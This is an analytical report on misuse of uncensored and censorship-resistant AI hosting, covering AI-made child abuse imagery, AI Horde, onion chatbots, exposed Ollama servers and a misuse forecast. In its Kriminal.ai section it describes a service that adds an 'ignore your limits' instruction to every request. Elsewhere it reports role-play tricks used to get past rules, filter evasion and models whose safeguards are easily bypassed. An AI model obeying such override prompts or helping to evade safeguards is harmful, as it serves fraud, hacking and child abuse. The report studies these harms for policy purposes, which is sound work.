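The best data on AI-made CSAM come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts may legally view and assess such images. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), they first saw AI-made examples in spring 2023 and the first realistic videos in 2024. They counted 13 such videos that year and 3,443 in 2025. They put 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos not made with AI, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026).

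The number of AI-made child sexual abuse images is also growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirmed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). In 2025, AI-made images were 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that analysts recorded, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

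These are counts of what analysts found, so they could rise because people make more or because analysts find more. The counts probably miss a lot, since offenders exchange files privately and the best fakes look like photographs. Sometimes analysts can tell an image is fake only because they recognise the victim and know the event never happened. The 1% is the share of abuse images that come from AI, so it doesn't measure how much of what people make with AI is abusive.

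IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make CSAM. Its analysts have seen dark web forum users warn each other against AI services that run on a company's computers, because the company could keep records. Some forums ban users who try to use those services for CSAM. In December 2025 the analysts examined a forum that offered 202 custom models. Many such models are LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a general image model to one subject, and can imitate a particular person after training on a few dozen pictures. Some of the 202 imitated known abuse victims, so offenders can now make new images of people who were abused years ago.

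This is good evidence about offenders who organise in forums and care about anonymity, but weaker evidence about the ordinary web. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes companion sites there that offer image generation and sexual chats with simulated children. Members of the public found them through adverts on mainstream social media. Visitors don't choose the model, which could be open or closed. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that people have also used popular commercial chatbots to make such images. Open models are probably behind much of the AI-made CSAM, but nobody has published the proportion.

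Children are also reporting fakes of themselves. A British removal service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the images may have been altered without AI.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) covers models that imitate real people on Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share image models. Among models based on Flux, an open-weight image generator, those imitating an identifiable person made up 35% of models and 21% of downloads on Civitai, and 14.5% of models and 3.3% of monthly downloads on Hugging Face. Among models based on the older Stable Diffusion, imitations of real people had a lower share of downloads, at 8.5% on Civitai and 0.05% of monthly downloads on Hugging Face.

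People also make models of real people for parody or fan art, so not all of these models produce sexual images. The study counts models for sexual content separately, and these received 12% of the Flux downloads on Civitai. Some models could belong to both groups, so adding the percentages could overstate the total.

### Lawful uses

Fiction and role-play seem to be the largest specific use. Ordinary chatbots often refuse to write explicit sex or graphic violence, which novelists in most democracies are now free to write. Lin and colleagues label all of it malicious, which overstates the problem, but some of it involves children. They describe Muah.AI, a role-play service that runs two uncensored models and had more than 14,000 active users on its chat server. The service prohibits scenarios involving child sexual abuse, but some users evade the rule, for example by having an adult character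 play a "baby daughter". Nobody has measured how common this is across such services.

Security testers need models that don't refuse, because they check systems by attacking them with permission. Lin and colleagues found 413 models for offensive security. Some come from companies such as WhiteRabbitNeo, which advertises a web version with example questions about launching attacks. A criminal could ask the same questions, so neither the model nor the prompt shows whether the target agreed to the test. NPR's interviewees also mention police using the models to simulate terrorist attacks and investigators using them to catch offenders.

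Lin and colleagues' list of "malicious functionalities" also includes medical advice and anatomy, with 390 models. They explain that questions in such fields involve sensitive knowledge and are more likely to trigger refusals. A patient asking about a dangerous drug interaction isn't committing a crime, and the main risk is a wrong answer. Lawyers who need to discuss the evidence in a sexual assault case might get similar refusals, but neither study counts legal uses.

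Refusals can also be political. The American search company Perplexity made R1 1776 from a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, so that it would answer questions on subjects that Beijing censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. R1 1776 is the second most liked model that Lin and colleagues flagged as uncensored, so their study of cybercrime includes an anti-censorship project. Sokhansanj's test of compliance has a related problem, because some of its "unsafe" prompts reflect Chinese rules on AI. Removing refusals isn't always enough in such cases, because a model can repeat the official line instead of refusing.

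Privacy is a weaker argument for uncensored models in particular, because any open-weight model that runs at home keeps prompts private, with or without its safeguards. Many developers may not have wanted an uncensored model. 10a Labs found that 30% of the GitHub applications use Dolphin models, and attributes this mainly to Dolphin being available by default in Ollama. That explanation fits poorly with its view that the lack of safeguards in these applications is deliberate.

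Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, makes an argument that doesn't depend on any of these uses. He told NPR that a few companies now decide what is acceptable, and that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would lock in their power. This is a reason to let people choose their own limits, but the children whose images offenders use have no say in those choices.

### Models, downloads and requests

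What matters most is the share of requests that are abusive, and neither the number of models nor the number of downloads measures it. Suppose a share $a$ of applications is malicious, and each receives on average $k$ times as many requests as each of the others. Then the malicious applications' share of requests is

$$s = \frac{ak}{ak + (1 - a)}$$

If $a$ is 25%, as 10a Labs estimates, then $s$ is 25% when all applications are equally busy, 3% if the malicious ones are a tenth as busy as the others, and 77% if they are ten times as busy. Nobody knows $k$. GitHub users can star projects they like, and the 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, so most probably have few users. One developer's two tools for hacking and malware have 226 stars, about 2% of the total. But malicious applications may not collect many stars, since people have little reason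 to endorse them publicly.

Even a correct value of $s$ would not measure the share of abusive requests, because people can ask a malware tool harmless questions and ask a general chatbot for help with a crime. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to work out how much explosive would destroy a building. These studies would count that use only as an ordinary download.

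Download counts reflect actual use better than the number of models does, but they are also distorted. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and that one person who starts a fresh rented machine each day downloads the model again each time. Someone who downloads it once and runs it for a year counts only once.

Services that route requests to many different models could in principle measure directly what people ask uncensored models for. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, one of the largest such services, and concluded that people rarely run uncensored models in the cloud. That is true of OpenRouter's catalogue, but Lin and colleagues found 52 web services that also run such models for their customers. The operators of those services could count what people ask for, but they have little reason to publish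 it. Nobody seems to have surveyed the users either, which would be the most direct way to learn what they want from a model that doesn't refuse.

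## Who has hosted AI models on anonymous or volunteer networks?

Volunteers, anonymous operators of onion sites, and people who left a server open by accident have all hosted AI models for strangers. AI Horde, a volunteer pool, reports far more use than the chatbots on onion sites, which have been small and slow. The criminals who security firms have studied mostly rent or steal access to mainstream models instead. Nearly all the usage figures come from the people who run the services.

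### AI Horde

AI Horde has offered free image and text generation since September 2022. Volunteers run open-weight models on their own graphics cards, and people can use them without an account. According to AI Horde's *Our Mission*, users can't buy priority in the queue, only earn it by lending computing power. A Luxembourg non-profit called Haidra runs the central servers and has counted over 170 million images and 250 million text requests so far.

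Its founder, who blogs as dbzer0, reported in *State of the AI Horde* (2023) that the network averaged 356,378 images and 45,248 texts a day in early 2023. dbzer0's *Ludicrous Speed!* puts the first year's total at about 84 million images and 30 million texts. That leaves about 86 million images and 220 million texts for the roughly three years since, or about 75,000 images and 190,000 texts a day. Image use has therefore dropped a lot while text use has grown, possibly because people now have many other ways to make images.

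Much of the use looks ordinary, though the available tools don't show what people ask the models for. AI Horde lists about 90 clients and tools, including plug-ins for the image editors GIMP and Krita, several games, and a program that writes descriptions of images for people who need them. One web client, ArtBot, has produced over 39 million images, nearly a quarter of the total. Several of the text clients are for role-play with fictional characters, also a common use of the uncensored models on Hugging Face.

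Some AI Horde users have persistently tried to make CSAM. dbzer0's *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion* describes weeks of work on the problem by March 2023. The founder had banned such content from the start, let volunteers set their own blocklists, blocked VPNs, and screened every request for suspect wording. Users kept looking for ways around the screening, even though the service was recording their failed attempts. The founder then added a second filter on the volunteers' machines, which checks every image and censors any that combines sexual content with signs that the subject is a child. According to AI Horde's documentation, the checks now also include human review and always run.

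The main reason for the ban was legal risk. The founder wasn't sure whether making such images for personal use was illegal, and chose to be safe. In replies to the post, the project added that volunteers didn't want to generate these images and would "run very real risks" if anyone found them on their machines. It thought its own servers were at risk too.

One critic asked why volunteers couldn't decide which requests to accept. That might work in a network without a central server, but AI Horde's server hands out every job, so one volunteer's choice could create legal trouble for the whole project. The critic also argued that artificial images harm no child and could replace real ones. The second claim is speculation, and the first is false for many images, since the IWF has found offenders adapting models to imitate known victims.

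The founder's account is good evidence that the attempts happened, because the founder could see the requests and had no obvious reason to invent a problem that embarrasses the project. But the post doesn't include the number of attempts or of people making them, and the only evidence of the filter's accuracy is the founder's own testing.

AI Horde also doesn't fully meet the definition of an open AI network. Volunteers' machines fetch their jobs from one central interface, so Haidra could ban users or close the service. The software is free, and dbzer0 told the critic that anyone could run an uncensored version. But whoever did so would have to recruit new volunteers, who would face the legal risk that the filters reduce.

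### Chatbots on onion sites

On 18 December 2024, an anonymous developer called "root" announced OnionGPT on a dark web forum and posted instructions for making methamphetamine as a demonstration. Root told Thalen, in *An 'uncensored' dark web AI chatbot offers step-by-step guides*, that the service ran an uncensored Llama model with 13.3 billion parameters on self-owned hardware, including a Mac Mini. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that size takes up less than 7 GB. Visitors could ask one question at a time, without follow-ups.

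root claimed more than 5,000 responses a day and half a million visitors. The first number means one answer every 17 seconds, which is feasible for a small model if the answers are short. The second is much less informative, because Tor hides repeat visits and, as the decoy forums showed, many visits are automated.

root believed that information "should be accessible freely no matter what", but banned content about minors after noticing that some users were trying to produce it. OnionGPT's operator and AI Horde's founder therefore ended up with the same rule, despite having very different views about moderation. root also promised to comply with a police order to close the service "if absolutely required". An onion address hides a server, but it doesn't stop the operator from giving in.

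Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told Thalen that few people would use Tor to reach a chatbot that was probably less capable than the ordinary ones. He added that people who want to make drugs or bombs have more trouble getting materials than instructions. The second argument doesn't apply to malware or CSAM, because the model's output is the harmful product.

DIG AI was more openly criminal. The security firm Resecurity first noticed it on 29 September 2025, and Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) reports the firm's findings. Anyone with Tor Browser could use it without registering. Its operator, "Pitch", also ran an underground market and promoted DIG AI there. Resecurity found banners for it on markets selling drugs and stolen card data. In the firm's tests, DIG AI wrote working malicious scripts. Some tasks took three to five minutes, so Resecurity suspected that the operator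 had limited computing power.

Press reports also mention about 10,000 requests in the first 24 hours. Red Hot Cyber's *DIG AI* (2025) attributes the figure to Pitch, who boasted of it on a darknet forum. That is about one request every nine seconds. A service that needs minutes for some tasks could manage that rate only if most requests were short or if it handled many at once. Even if the figure is right, it may overstate regular use, because a launch attracts people who try the service once, including security researchers.

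Pitch also said that DIG AI ran on its own infrastructure without outside cloud firms, and that part of it was based on "ChatGPT Turbo". These claims conflict because OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its Turbo models. Either the model was something else, or DIG AI was forwarding some prompts to OpenAI, which could have cut it off. Underhill (2026), in *DIG AI*, points out that Resecurity didn't verify the model.

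In its most serious finding, Resecurity says it worked with police to preserve evidence of people using DIG AI to make highly realistic CSAM, but it doesn't say how many people did so. Paganini (2025) repeats Resecurity's findings in *DIG AI*, so the wide press coverage amounts to one source. Resecurity also sells protection against such threats, so it has a reason to emphasise them.

Other operators charge for access. Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops* summarises research by Group-IB, another security firm, which found several vendors selling uncensored models that run behind Tor. Prices started at $30 a month, and the vendors had more than 1,000 users between them. If that is close to the true number, very few criminals pay for such models, although many more talk about AI. Underhill reports that the security firm Flashpoint recorded nearly 7.5 million posts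 about AI and criminal activity in August 2026, 34% more than in July.

### Servers left open

Some people host a model for strangers without meaning to. Ollama, a program for running models at home, has no built-in password check. When installed directly on a computer, it answers only requests from that computer. But changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and the standard installation with Docker, a tool for packaging software, can do the same.

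*Silent Brothers* reports that SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning firm Censys found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of all the hosts advertised tool-calling, so a stranger might be able to use their models to run code or operate other software.

At least 201 hosts, or 0.11% of the total, used a standard "uncensored" prompt that tells the model to drop its safeguards. The true number may be higher, because the scan could detect only prompts that servers exposed, and a model already modified not to refuse doesn't need such a prompt. If all 201 hosts belonged to the core, they would make up only 0.9% of it. An owner who chooses an uncensored prompt isn't necessarily doing anything illegal.

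The total number of addresses found overstates the network's size at any one time. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and found 152,137 addresses in total, but an average of only 13,254 per day. Half appeared on five days or fewer, and 26.4% on a single day. Home internet connections often change address, so one machine can be counted several times.

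Changing addresses may also help explain why studies disagree about where the servers are. SentinelLABS placed 56% of hosts on the networks of telecom and home internet providers. Xu and colleagues gave more weight to addresses that stayed online longer, and found that ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 46.7% of the weighted total. By that measure, those companies could warn nearly half of the owners of exposed servers.

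Many of these servers would be of little use to a criminal. The most common model was SmolLM2-135M, a 271 MB download, which is tiny by current standards. By January 2026 it was on about 6,400 servers a day, roughly 40% of those online. Xu and colleagues suggest that people set up a server with a common model and then neglect it. Strangers may also have installed some copies while testing the servers, since Ollama lets anyone who can reach an open server add models to it.

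Logs from honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors do, show that people are looking for these servers. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found that question repeatedly in one honeypot's logs, and thinks the senders wanted to find open models to use, not necessarily to break in. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, ran decoys imitating Ollama for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated scans, but some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners, delete or alter models, or extract information.

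The decoys had no model behind them, so they provide no evidence of what visitors would have asked a working one. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use open servers to write spam and phishing messages while the owners pay for the electricity. That is plausible, but the researchers did not observe it happening. There is strong evidence that thousands of servers will answer anyone, because two teams measured it separately, but only weak evidence that criminals rely on them for AI answers.

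### Kriminal.ai

Kriminal.ai, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals, operates on the open web, and Google indexes it. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, from the security firm ThreatDown, describes paid plans from $12.99 to $99 a month. The site accepts cryptocurrency and sells dossiers on individuals, tracing of cryptocurrency payments, and help writing exploits.

Kriminal, a service advertised on a cybercrime network, relied on other companies' models, according to ThreatDown researchers who read the code that its site sends to visitors' browsers. The code listed xAI, the maker of Grok, as the main supplier and OpenRouter as the route to Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. Kriminal added an instruction to every request telling the model to ignore its limits, although it told potential customers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

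When the researchers asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered Grok 4. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats this answer as confirmation of what the code showed. But the code listed versions of Grok 3, so the two agree only on the company. The code is the better evidence because chatbots often misidentify themselves. It also listed Anthropic's Claude, but the chatbot didn't confirm this, and the code didn't show how Kriminal had obtained access.

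Kriminal advertised more than 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users, and it had reason to exaggerate. Even so, that is only about eight messages per user, so most users were probably just trying it out. At the advertised price of ten cents a message, 18,400 messages would have brought in $1,840, although subscriptions may have brought in more.

ThreatDown argues that using many suppliers makes Kriminal resilient because each company sees only its own part. This is true of the payment firm and the web host, but xAI is much better placed to notice the abuse because it receives the prompts, including the instruction to ignore the model's limits. If xAI cut it off, though, Kriminal could open another account or switch to another model.

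### Token-paid networks

There is little independent evidence of how much real traffic token-paid networks handle or what their users ask for. A network's own request count would be hard to interpret, because some requests may come from validators testing nodes. People who hold a network's token also benefit if it looks busy.

Content rules are just as hard to assess from outside. A gateway that requires accounts, such as the Bittensor-based service Chutes, could enforce rules on its own customers, but those rules wouldn't apply to someone who reached a node another way. An operator whose node generates CSAM for a stranger faces the same kind of legal risk as an AI Horde volunteer. AI Horde protects its volunteers by giving them all the same filter, but a token-paid network may penalise an operator who adds a filter when others don't.

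### Where abusers go when they have a choice

| Case | Reported scale | Who counted | Evidence of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Horde | Tens of thousands of images and hundreds of thousands of texts a day | Operator | Founder saw persistent attempts to make CSAM |
| OnionGPT | Over 5,000 responses a day | Operator | Operator saw attempts to make content about minors |
| DIG AI | About 10,000 requests on the first day | Operator | Resecurity reports users making CSAM |
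| Open Ollama servers | 13,254 online on an average day | Xu and colleagues | Scans and attempted break-ins, but no record of prompts |
| Kriminal.ai | Over 18,400 messages in total | Operator | Sells criminal services openly |

Cybercriminals seem to care more about capability and convenience than about hosting that nobody can shut down. Kriminal's customers could have downloaded an uncensored model for free, but some were willing to pay for one that mainstream companies run and can switch off. ThreatDown (2026) found that criminal AI services increasingly rely on rented access to leading models. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* similarly concludes that criminals rent AI, hijack it or "simply prompt it".

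Hijacking can be as easy as buying stolen logins. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) analysed data from 5,871 infected computers, released on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained thousands of valid session tokens, which let a thief use an account without its password.

However, security firms would miss a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home. ThreatDown also counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their publishers advertise as free of guardrails, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Most of those downloads may be harmless, but criminals could still run models locally more often than they rent them.

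People who want to make CSAM have fewer easy options, which is partly why offenders on dark web forums prefer open models. Some less careful offenders tried AI Horde while it was recording their attempts. In 2025, the IWF found AI-made abuse imagery on mainstream commercial platforms as well as on the dark web.

A chatbot on an onion site has little to offer either group. A hacker can rent a better model, and an offender with a suitable graphics card can generate images at home without letting a stranger read the prompts. It is most useful to people who want something mainstream chatbots refuse, lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves, and will trust an anonymous operator. OnionGPT and DIG AI suggest that such people exist, but their operators' claims are too unreliable for an estimate of how many.

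## What misuse should we expect of censorship-resistant model hosting?

Hosts that run AI models for strangers and are hard to shut down will probably stay small, and most of their users will probably use them lawfully. The most common illegal use will probably be generating sexual material involving children or involving real people who haven't consented. AI-assisted fraud and hacking will probably happen mostly elsewhere, because criminals can rent mainstream models or run open ones themselves.

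The hosts in question are chatbots at onion addresses, volunteer pools without a central operator, and token-paid networks whose nodes users can reach directly. The forecast rests on four premises:

1. Most people use an ordinary service when it does what they want. In the average country, only about 6.7% of Tor users visited onion services on a given day in 2019.
2. Some of the people whom ordinary services refuse will look elsewhere. AI Horde and OnionGPT both banned sexual content about minors, and both operators saw users trying to make it anyway.
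3. Every answer from a model costs money, so a public host needs donors, customers or a token subsidy.
4. Anyone can download open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones.

### Who chooses the resistant host

Let $p$ be the share of potential users who have a forbidden purpose, meaning something illegal that ordinary hosts refuse. Let $a$ be the share of those people who choose the resistant host, and $b$ the share of everyone else who does. The forbidden share of the host's users is then

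$$f = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

In a population of one million with $p$ = 0.5%, $a$ = 20% and $b$ = 1%, 5,000 people have a forbidden purpose. Of these, 1,000 choose the resistant host, as do 9,950 of the other 995,000 people. The forbidden share is about 9%, although only 0.5% of the population has such a purpose. If $b$ rises to 5%, the host gains about 40,000 other users and the forbidden share falls to about 2%, but the number of abusers is still 1,000. A low forbidden share is therefore not evidence that a host does little harm.

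For a given $p$, the share depends only on the ratio $a/b$:

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

Tor gives a rough idea of how large this ratio can be. Explicit searches for CSAM appeared in 11.1% of sessions on the Tor search engine Ahmia. If each session were a different person and $p$ were 0.5%, people who wanted CSAM would be about 25 times as likely as others to search there. If $p$ were 2%, they would be about six times as likely. Nobody knows $p$, and sessions aren't people, so these figures only suggest that the ratio can be well above one.

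The value of $b$ depends a lot on how strict ordinary services are. Suppose that 3% of the million people want something lawful that mainstream chatbots refuse, such as explicit fiction, and that 30% of them use the resistant host. Of the people with neither this reason nor a forbidden purpose, suppose 0.2% use it. The host then has 1,000 users with a forbidden purpose, 9,000 whom other services turned away for lawful requests, and 1,930 others, so the forbidden share is about 8%. If an ordinary company starts serving the lawful requests and attracts 90% of those 9,000 people, the share rises to 26%, though the number of users with a forbidden purpose is still 1,000.

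Companies like this already exist. 10a Labs describes Venice.ai, which openly sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones and an uncensored one that costs $0.20 per million input tokens. A novelist whose request a mainstream chatbot refuses can use Venice.ai without needing Tor.

We should therefore expect the share of users with a forbidden purpose to differ widely between hosts. It seems likely to be a few percent on a volunteer pool with convenient apps, where $b$ is relatively high. On a chatbot that people can reach only through Tor, it is probably between a tenth and a half (about 60% confidence). These users' share of requests could be higher still. If 9% of users are abusers and each sends five times as many requests as other users, they send a third of all requests.

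### How far behind the models are

The quality of open-weight models also affects who uses these hosts, since a resistant host can offer only models whose weights are available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a composite benchmark to find when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

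The lag changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap may be larger.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from several hacking benchmarks. The best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 171 for the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

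In its July tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a smaller gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so we can't tell from these results how well either model would do against a company that had them. AISI and Epoch AI tested different models on different tasks, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show that the gap grew between July and October.

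People who run models at home are usually further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a shared host with data-centre hardware could offer a model up to about nine months newer than one that runs well at home. That is a real advantage for difficult work such as finding software flaws, but it matters much less for images or scam emails, which older models already make well enough.

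### The forecast by kind of misuse

We rank misuses below by the number of requests we should expect for each on public, unfiltered censorship-resistant hosts. The confidence is our judgement, not a calculation, of the probability that a misuse takes exactly that place in the ranking.

| Rank | Misuse | Needs a hidden host? | Could run the model at home? | Could rent a mainstream model? | Confidence |
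|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sexual imagery of children, or of real people without consent | Only without a suitable graphics card | Yes | Rarely for children, sometimes for adults | 80% |
| 2 | Malware and hacking | Rarely | Yes, but weaker or slower models | Yes, by evading safeguards | 50% |
| 3 | Drug and weapons advice | Rarely | Yes, for most questions | Sometimes | 45% |
| 4 | Fraud | No | Yes | Yes | 50% |
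| 5 | Extremist propaganda | No | Yes | Often | 60% |

People who make sexual imagery of children have the strongest reason to avoid companies that could keep records. They also have good reason to avoid a stranger's server, so most AI-made child sexual abuse material will probably continue to come from people's own computers or ordinary web services (about 85% confidence). Censorship-resistant hosts will attract offenders who lack the hardware or skill to run models themselves. These are a minority of offenders, but this misuse ranks first because few other users have as much reason to use such hosts.

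Adults are easier to target through mainstream services. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, recall the controversy in early 2026 over the image generator of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people used to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. Those users did not need a hidden host. Written role-play doesn't require one either, since services on the open web already sell it. Lin and colleagues report that one of them, Muah.AI, charges $19.99 a month.

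The evidence on **malware** has changed quickly. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that criminals mostly adopted mainstream AI products, and that beginners got little from coding assistants because ready-made attack scripts already existed. They also found signs that mainstream safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm.

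Since then, open-weight models have become much better at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Their employer, Anthropic, sells competing closed models, but AISI has no such interest and reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

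Anyone who can spend $1,000 on an attack can rent ordinary GPUs or buy access from the model's developer, which is often cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long hacking run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two closed Anthropic models. A hidden host would make the attacker harder to trace, but it would probably be slower and have an older model. Malware still ranks second because vendors already advertise hacking chatbots behind Tor, and less skilled customers seem willing to try them.

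Requests for **drug and weapons advice** could easily outnumber requests for malware, because anyone can ask about methamphetamine but few people know how to use an exploit. Many people will ask out of curiosity, and a small model on a laptop can answer most of these questions.

Advice on biological weapons is the exception that matters most. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with possible weapons uses that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. Someone planning an attack would want a strong model and no record of using it, so a hidden host with data-centre hardware would suit them unusually well. Very few people would plan such an attack, but one success could do more damage than everything else in the table, so the low rank doesn't mean the risk is low.

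**Fraud** is probably a much bigger problem than its rank suggests. Hughes and colleagues found that AI's clearest effects on cybercrime were in work that was already highly automated, such as social media bots, search manipulation and some romance scams. These schemes need a lot of cheap text. A split volunteer pool producing 2.8 tokens a second would take about 41 days to write 100,000 messages of 100 tokens one after another. A mainstream service or a small model at home would be far faster.

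People can also use mainstream models without paying. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to 64 mainstream AI services so that other programs can use it, and 93% dated from 2026. The most popular had 75,841 stars on GitHub, more than six times the combined total for the 1,643 applications built on uncensored models. Most of the people who starred it are probably programmers who want free coding help. But if fraudsters can use mainstream models for free, they have little reason to look for a volunteer network.

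**Extremist propaganda** comes last because writing it is easier than finding an audience, which a resistant AI host doesn't provide. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of research on misuse, describes a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to automatically post what the review calls propaganda. A model that runs on a laptop could write similar posts today.

### Where AI hosts differ from onion sites

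Drug sales dominate payments on Tor, but this forecast excludes them because a model can't deliver physical goods. Darknet markets connect buyers with sellers, whereas someone who wants a fake image or a malicious script needs only the model. A censorship-resistant model host therefore has no vendor network to disrupt, but it also can't rely on vendors to attract customers.

Trade in custom models is an exception because their makers and users need somewhere to meet, such as the abuse forum that the IWF examined. The models are files on a website, so the record of abuse sites on Tor applies to them directly. Offenders will almost certainly keep exchanging them on such sites (about 90% confidence).

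Unlike websites, models make new material on request, so even a fairly small host could produce a great deal of it. At AI Horde's recent rate of about 75,000 images a day, an unfiltered pool would make about 270,000 illegal images a year if 1% of its output were illegal. For comparison, IWF analysts recorded 449,298 abuse images of all kinds in 2025. The model's developers would have little chance of noticing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that once the weights are public, developers can't monitor how people use a model or trace misuse to its source. It adds that people can remove any labelling built into the weights, so the images might carry no sign that a model made them.

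Cost works against this, because someone has to pay for the computing, and customers who pay can leave a trail for police. Volunteers in an image pool also risk having illegal pictures on their machines, unlike Tor's relay operators, who only pass on traffic. That risk gives them a strong reason to filter requests, as AI Horde does, or to stop taking part. We should expect large unfiltered volunteer pools to be rare (about 75% confidence), unless a network pays node operators enough to ignore the risk.

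### Is Tor the wrong comparison?

Tor's record might be almost useless for predicting how people will misuse AI hosts. People went to onion sites because they needed something that only other people could provide, such as drugs, stolen cards or new abuse images. A person with an open-weight model can make the illegal product alone, so a sensible offender would run a free private copy rather than send prompts to a stranger. On this view, $a$ is close to zero for AI hosts, and their remaining users are mostly hobbyists who like free image generation.

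Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Western intelligence agencies that powerful hacking tools can no longer be reserved for well-meaning users, since open-weight models are freely available. If so, closing resistant hosts would barely affect what hackers can do.

Much of this is right, and it explains why the forecast has most CSAM coming from home computers and most malware from rented models. It is also a good reason not to assume that the share of AI hosts serving CSAM will match the share of distinct onion sites that do, which is about a fifth.

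The assumption that offenders will choose the safest option is weak. Many of those who turned to AI Horde and DIG AI could presumably have run open models in private, and many abusers on Tor used public sites even though they had safer choices. Convenience evidently matters to offenders too. Phones also can't run the largest models, so some people will always depend on somebody else's hardware.

These cases show that $a$ isn't zero, but not whether it is 1% or 20%. The selection effect carries over from Tor because it applies to any service that accepts people whom others refuse. The ranking of misuses relies mainly on evidence about AI, so it would hold up fairly well without the evidence from Tor.

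### What would prove the forecast wrong

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) tests warnings about open-weight models against events. Lambert had argued that openly releasing a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos would speed up existing cyber harm without changing its nature. About a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, there was little public evidence of a change. A run of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October", and Lambert now largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it. The disclosures don't settle whether the argument was right, since defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws.

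These observations, by the end of 2028, would count against the forecast for resistant hosts:

- **Different abuse in first place.** An operator or a research team publishes a random sample of requests to an unfiltered public host that offers image models, and illegal sexual material isn't the largest illegal category.
- **CSAM from shared hosts.** The IWF or police trace more than a fifth of the AI-made abuse imagery they examine to onion chatbots, volunteer pools or token-paid networks.
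- **Hackers moving to hidden hosts.** Security firms find more criminals using hidden AI hosts than renting or hijacking ordinary ones. This could happen if mainstream safeguards became much harder to evade and ordinary hosts of open-weight models adopted them too.
- **Mass use.** A network that no company can switch off gains ten million regular users. The selection formula would still apply, but the prediction that these hosts stay small would be wrong.
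- **Almost no abuse.** An unfiltered onion chatbot turns out to have a forbidden share below 1%. That would suggest that abusers really do stay at home, and that Tor was a poor guide to selection too.

An increase in the number of uncensored models, or in the IWF's count of AI-made images, wouldn't be enough on its own to show misuse of censorship-resistant hosting, because both could rise even if people made every one of those images on their own computers.

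## Which interventions could work on open AI networks?

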